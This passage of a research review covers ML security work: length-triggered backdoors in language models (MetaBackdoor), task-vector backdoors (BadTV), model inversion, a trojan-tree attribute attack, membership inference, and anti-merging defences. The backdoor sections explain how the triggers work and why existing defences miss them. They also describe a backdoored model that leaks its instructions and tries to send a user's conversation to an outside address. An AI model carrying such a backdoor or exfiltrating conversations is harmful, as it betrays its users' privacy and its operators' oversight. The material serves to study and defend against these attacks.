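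Ninety poisoned samples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. A clean model gives the attacker's answer about a quarter of the time because there are four topics. Ninety may not be enough in practice, because real training data contain many long texts with correct labels, and each is evidence against the attacker's rule. A large collection could easily contain thousands of these texts. When Wen and colleagues mixed in 100, success fell to 95% for a rule based on a minimum length and to 78% for one based on an exact length.

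The researchers also ran three controlled tests on Gemma-3-4B to find what activates the backdoor. In one, they took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate it, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. When they added 40 or 80 to every number, the model still answered "World" for 24% of the texts, its normal rate. Doubling the numbers, which doubles the distance between any two tokens, raised the rate to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. In another, they padded a 50-token text with 50 dummy tokens that attention ignores, and the model's response did not change. The backdoor therefore depends on the distances between the tokens that attention compares, not on the size of the input.

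The remaining test measured how easily a simple classifier could tell long texts from short ones using the model's internal state at each layer. In a clean model, this becomes harder towards the output, as the model settles on a topic and length becomes irrelevant. In the backdoored model, the classifier could still tell them apart perfectly up to the last layer. A defender with white-box access might be able to look for this difference.

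A text one token short of the threshold sometimes activates the backdoor too, because neighbouring positions have very similar codes.

Existing defences did poorly, and the tests show why:

- ONION deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive setting it lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because the deletions made some texts too short.
- BAIT searches a model for outputs that seem tied to a hidden condition. It found nothing relevant.
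- STRIP mixes an input with random texts and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. It worked only when the added text, about 60 tokens, pushed the input past the attacker's threshold.

Further training on an unrelated task did not remove a backdoor of this kind either. It still worked about 40% of the time.

Wen and colleagues think such backdoors can be detected. A tester who suspects one can vary an input's length while keeping its meaning constant, and look for sudden changes in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives companies similar advice and suggests comparing behaviour at 500 and 5,000 tokens. This should expose a trigger that requires a minimum length fairly quickly, but one that requires an exact length would take much more testing.

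The same trigger can also make a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions. More unusually, an innocent user can activate the backdoor by talking to the model for long enough. In a simulation, the model tried to send the conversation to an outside address in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in about three-quarters of trials above 700. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, not a reliable way to steal data. The longest conversations account for only 32 trials, and the check compared only the first 30 tokens of the leaked text with the real conversation. Any harm also depends on whether the surrounding software carries out the model's request.

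### Backdoors in parameters that people add and subtract

MetaBackdoor gets into a model through training data, but a user can also pick up a backdoor by combining ready-made models, without training anything. In task arithmetic, a form of model merging, the user takes a model that someone has trained for a task and subtracts the original model's parameters from its parameters. The difference, called a task vector, represents what the model learned. Adding it to another model of the same design gives that model the skill, while subtracting it is meant to make a model forget the skill.

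An ordinary backdoor survives addition but not subtraction, which moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, a paper that Sakuma co-authored, get around this by combining two backdoors with opposite signs:

τ = α₁τ₁ − α₂τ₂

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are task vectors with different backdoors, and α₁ and α₂ set their strengths. Adding τ to the model introduces the backdoor from τ₁, while subtracting it reverses both signs and introduces the backdoor from τ₂. The backdoors interfere little with each other as long as their effects on the model are nearly unrelated.

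BadTV succeeded more than 98% of the time for most of the attack methods that Hsu and colleagues built into their image classifiers, and between 92% and 100% of the time on five language models that classify text. The success rates for subtraction overstate the danger, because the attack then makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on a task that its user has little reason to use it for. After subtraction, the model has mostly forgotten the task, and it gets only about 6% of road signs right.

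Unlike MetaBackdoor, BadTV in these tests used triggers that were part of the input, such as a pattern over a picture or a short string in a text. Defences still failed to detect it, partly because its two backdoors obscure each other's traces. The poisoned vectors were also almost exactly the same size as a clean one. A defence designed for merged models could suppress the backdoor only by destroying the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean data left BadTV's success rate above 92%, compared with about 40% for MetaBackdoor, though the models and tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

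Merging alone can weaken the attack. When the user's model already combined seven other tasks, the attack's success rate dropped sharply in most settings. Adding the poisoned vector at a fifth of its full strength also weakened the attack, but it reduced accuracy, which fell to 73% even with a clean vector. Sakuma and co-authors have also worked on preventing merging altogether, but that protects a model's owner from copying and doesn't help a user who has downloaded a poisoned model.

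## Extracting private data from models and preventing the copying of models

The owner of a published model can lose control of both the model and the private data used to train it. Kusano and Sakuma (2017), in *Estimation of Training Data Distribution from Probabilistic Classifier using Generative Adversarial Networks*, consider a company that puts a classifier on people's phones so that it works offline. The company keeps the training data secret, but anyone with one of the phones has the model. Kusano and Sakuma show that, under certain conditions, their Classifier-to-Generator attack can use the model alone to find out what the training data look like.

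### Generating samples like the private data

The attacker wants to sample from P(X | Y = y), the distribution of inputs X with a chosen label y. If the model recognises faces and y is one person, this distribution covers the ways that person can look in a photo.

Adjusting random pixels until the classifier labels them as y with high confidence tends to produce a meaningless pattern. This happens for much the same reason that adversarial examples exist: a classifier can assign high confidence to pictures in which a person sees nothing. Kusano and Sakuma therefore train a generator, PreImageGAN, using public data that resemble the private data. A second network pushes the generator towards natural-looking samples, while the classifier under attack indicates how strongly each sample resembles y, which is information the public data lack. The attack can work even if the attacker has no example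 of y.

The attack recovers a distribution rather than any individual's record. How much this threatens privacy depends on what the label stands for. If it stands for "pneumonia", the attacker gets typical scans that belong to no particular patient, like those a textbook might provide. If it stands for one person, typical samples show that person's face, which is a privacy problem even if no generated picture exactly matches a training photo. Differential privacy may not help much, because it protects single records and this attack recovers what all the records under a label have in common. Wang and Kurz (2021), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, likewise note that differential privacy does not explicitly defend against model inversion.

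Wang and Kurz also criticise the attack itself because the quality of its samples depends on how much the public data overlap with the private data, which they say limits its practical use. The public data need not include the target label, but they must share relevant features with the private data. For example, a generator can learn pen strokes from handwritten letters and combine them into digits. Photographs of landscapes would presumably be of little use against a face recogniser.

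Their own attack uses several models at once. They split a set of handwritten digits into four parts, trained a classifier on each, and trained one generator to satisfy all four classifiers. They then used a separate classifier to test whether the generated digits were recognisable. Results generally improved with more models. Public images of letters also helped, but the attack worked without any public data. Participants in federated learning may be able to run a similar attack because they receive successive versions of the shared model.

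Later attacks reduced the need for public data that resemble the private data, but did not remove it. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, use a single ready-made generator against many different classifiers, and report meaningful pictures even when the public data differ strongly from the private data. *Patch-MI* (2023) still described reliance on similar public data as a formidable obstacle, and proposed building pictures from small patches of public ones. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* uses the classifier under attack to label the public pictures, so that the generator learns which features matter for each label. It also criticises earlier attacks for recovering only one example per label, though Kusano and Sakuma had already aimed to recover a whole distribution.

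### A planted tree that gives away an attribute

An attacker who takes part in training a model can do more than study the finished model. Sakuma's poster on the RIKEN team's work in fiscal 2024 describes an attribute inference attack on gradient-boosted decision trees, which the team presented at that year's IEEE Euro S&P conference. The poster does not name the paper's authors. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record, such as whether the person is over 40, and outputs a number. Boosting trains many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. According to the poster, other researchers had studied attribute inference intensively for deep neural networks but not for boosted trees.

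In the attack, a participant in federated learning inserts a "trojan tree" that causes the model to leak a hidden attribute. The team reports that the attack always predicts the true value. The poster states no conditions for this beyond the federated setting and the inserted tree, and it doesn't describe the tree's design, but the way boosting works suggests what perfect recovery would require. The simplest such tree would ask about the hidden attribute and add a different number to the total for each answer. For that to work every time:

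- the attacker must be able to contribute a tree, and the other participants must accept it
- the model must have access to the record's real attribute value when it makes a prediction
- the attacker must see a score precise enough to separate the planted tree's number from everything else in the total

If the tree works this way, a perfect result is less surprising, because the model uses the attribute as an input and reveals it in its output, so the attacker does not have to guess it from correlated data. Returning only "yes" or "no" instead of a score would probably prevent the attack in many cases. Participants might also prevent it by checking how much each new tree contributes to accuracy.

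### How serious membership inference is

In membership inference, the attacker starts with a complete record, whereas in attribute inference the record is incomplete and in model inversion the attacker may have none.

Sakuma does not appear to have published a membership inference attack. Neither the titles in DBLP's list up to April 2024 nor the papers highlighted on the RIKEN posters for fiscal 2024 and 2025 mention the subject. The closest work is the 2026 study of leaked benchmarks, which treats membership inference as a testing tool.

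Researchers often use these attacks to measure how much private information a model leaks. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that this overstates the danger. They set five conditions for a real threat:

- the training data allow an attacker to learn something sensitive with certainty
- the model is not overfitted, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data
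- the model's accuracy is within 5% of the best known for the task
- at least 95% of the records that the attack labels as members really are members
- the attack is affordable

The fourth condition depends on how common members are. Let *p* be their share among the records the attacker checks, TPR the share of members that the attack flags, and FPR the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Then

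Precision = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR)

Studies usually set *p*, the share of tested records that are members, to 50%. At that share, one early attack on a picture classifier had a precision of 97%, flagging 99% of members and about 3% of non-members. Jebreel and colleagues consider a *p* of 10% more realistic. Among 1,000 records with 100 members, the same attack would flag 99 members and about 28 non-members, so its precision would fall to 78%.

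They applied these tests to 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Where the papers gave enough information, 27 of 37 combinations used an overfitted model and 38 of 50 used one that was not competitive. Only 16 of the 61 reached the required precision, and eight of the 13 attacks required substantial resources, often because the attacker had to train dozens of additional models. No attack met every condition. One came close on handwritten digits, but it needed 50 additional models and identified only one member.

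The first condition rests on an argument about data, not on experiments. If the training data cover a whole population, as a census does, everybody already knows who is in them. If they cover only part of it, someone outside the data may share the details the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that defences such as differential privacy sacrifice accuracy, which can matter a lot in medicine, to guard against a weak threat.

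Their own figures support a fairly good reply. In the example above, the attack raises the attacker's belief that somebody is a member from 10% to 78%. If all the training records came from HIV patients, an insurer or employer would not need certainty to act on that. Membership is also harder to deny when the record is a genome or a scan, which hardly anyone else could share. The example was easy for the attacker, since the classifier was right about only 20% of new pictures. But a more recent attack on a model with 92% accuracy identified about 2% of the members with no false alarms. That model was not overfitted by the review's standard. It failed the test of competitiveness because the best known model reaches 99.5%, but plenty of organisations use models seven points below the record.

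The review does weaken this reply in one respect, because retraining the model with slightly different settings can change which records an attack flags. Still, a few people can face a serious risk even when the average risk is low. The review makes a good case against treating every successful attack in the literature as a practical danger, but a weaker case for leaving sensitive medical models undefended.

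### From marking a model to making it unmergeable

Watermarking is a defence against theft of the model itself. It lets owners prove that a suspected copy is theirs, typically because the model gives prearranged answers to a few secret inputs. This is technically a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose. A thief can try to erase the watermark by altering the model's parameters. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (2019), by Ryota Namba and Sakuma, makes the watermark depend mainly on the largest parameters, which a thief can hardly change without damaging the model.

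*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) tries to prevent one kind of model theft, whereas a watermark helps only after the theft. A company publishes a model trained for a special task under a licence, but a free-rider ignores the licence and merges the model with another one, gaining the skill within seconds. The paper's defence, PaRaMS, changes the published parameters so that the model gives exactly the same outputs as before but breaks when someone merges it.

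This is possible because merging usually works only between models with similar parameters. Training the same pretrained model for two different tasks moves its parameters only a little, so the average of the two resulting models still works. PaRaMS changes a model's parameters by a large amount without changing what the model computes.

One example is a network with one input *x* and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies *x* by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. The owner can swap the neurons, as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

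| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for *x* = 1 | Output for *x* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −2 | 3, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Neurons swapped | −2, 2 | 1, 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping does not change the network's outputs. If the free-rider's model is still almost identical to the original, averaging it with the unswapped network would do no harm, but averaging it with the swapped one would cancel the incoming weights, and the merged network would output zero for any input.

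A layer with *n* neurons has *n*! possible orders. PaRaMS looks for the one that puts the parameters as far as possible from those of the public pretrained model, which is a standard matching problem that a computer can solve quickly. It treats the attention layers differently. Attention multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys, so PaRaMS multiplies each query by a random factor and divides the matching key by the same factor. The product stays the same, but an average with another model's queries and keys comes out wrong. Protecting a medium-sized image model took about a minute. (Since every output stays the same, PaRaMS offers no protection against model inversion.)

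Sakuma's March 2026 poster reports that accuracy fell from about 98% to about 8% after merging. On a task with ten classes, 8% is no better than guessing. The 98% is a favourable starting figure, since some unprotected merges scored below 70%, but when Wei and colleagues merged pairs of models for seven image tasks, no protected merge scored above 20% on either task. The free-rider's model therefore loses the ability it already had as well as failing to gain the new one. Merged image generators produced little more than noise.

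The results for language models were weaker. When Wei and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama 2 to recognise emotions in text, protection lowered the merged model's accuracy from 97.6% to 21.4%. When they trained only a small add-on, a common way to adapt a language model with less computation, protection lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 52.7%. Only the random scaling applies to such add-ons.

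### Undoing the rearrangement

A free-rider who knows about PaRaMS can restore the neurons' original order. The pretrained model is public, and training has barely changed its parameters, so each shuffled neuron still closely resembles its original. In the small example, comparing the weights with those of a pretrained network whose incoming weights are 2.1 and −1.9 would immediately reveal the swap. The free-rider solves the same matching problem as the owner, but minimizes the distance instead of maximizing it.

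Wei and colleagues tested this themselves on a model that reads house numbers, with free-riders interested in six other tasks. Merging gave 84.1% accuracy without protection, 7.1% with PaRaMS, and 80.3% once the free-rider had undone the changes. As a remedy, they set a random 10% of the weights to zero after the rearrangement. This held the free-rider to 64.4% but lowered the published model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%. The phrase "without sacrificing accuracy" in the paper's subtitle is therefore true only of the version that a free-rider can undo.

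Wang, Yang and colleagues made this their main objection in *Model Unmerging* (September 2025). On eight image tasks, restoring the neurons' order brought the average accuracy of merged models to within 0.3 points of the unprotected level. Their comparison appears to leave out the step that sets weights to zero, but it shows that the rearrangement alone stops only free-riders who don't know about it.

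Their alternative, MergeLock, works on the attention layers, where an owner can mix the parameters together as well as rescale them. Attempts to undo it recovered only 1 to 15 points. This may overstate how well MergeLock protects a model, because the attempts used only rotations, which cannot reverse the way it stretches and mixes the parameters. The pretrained model is also public here, so a free-rider could try fitting a more general transformation to it.

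In November 2025, Chen, Tsai and colleagues raised a different objection in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, arguing that PaRaMS does too little damage to merged models. Their method, MergeGuard, does not keep the protected model exactly equivalent to the original. It retrains the model to spread what it has learned over many small weights, then shifts some of those weights so that they conflict with another model's. They report that merging lowers accuracy by an average of 30.76 points under PaRaMS and 52.11 under MergeGuard.

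These figures measure the drop in accuracy from the protected model on its own to the merged model, so they include the damage that merging does without any defence, which is about ten points by Chen and colleagues' numbers. The result for PaRaMS is also hard to reconcile with the other two papers. Chen and colleagues find that a protected model for handwritten digits still scores 96.02% after merging, whereas Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found scores of around 11% for such a model. The models differ in size, but Wei and colleagues also reported a collapse on the larger model that Chen and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues' introduction gives 96.02% as the accuracy from which MergeGuard brings the model down, which suggests a possible mix-up. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that PaRaMS is weak against an ordinary free-rider. The objection to PaRaMS is instead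 that an informed free-rider can easily undo it.

Even if nobody could undo the rearrangement, a free-rider could still use distillation, feeding unlabelled data to the protected model and training a new model on its answers. The new model merges normally, and in Wei and colleagues' test the merged model scored 82.3%. They consider this impractical because it took 3.8 hours, while training a model for the task directly took 2.6. But direct training requires labelled data, and labels are often the expensive part, so a free-rider with plenty of unlabelled pictures and nobody to label them could find the extra hour or so worthwhile.
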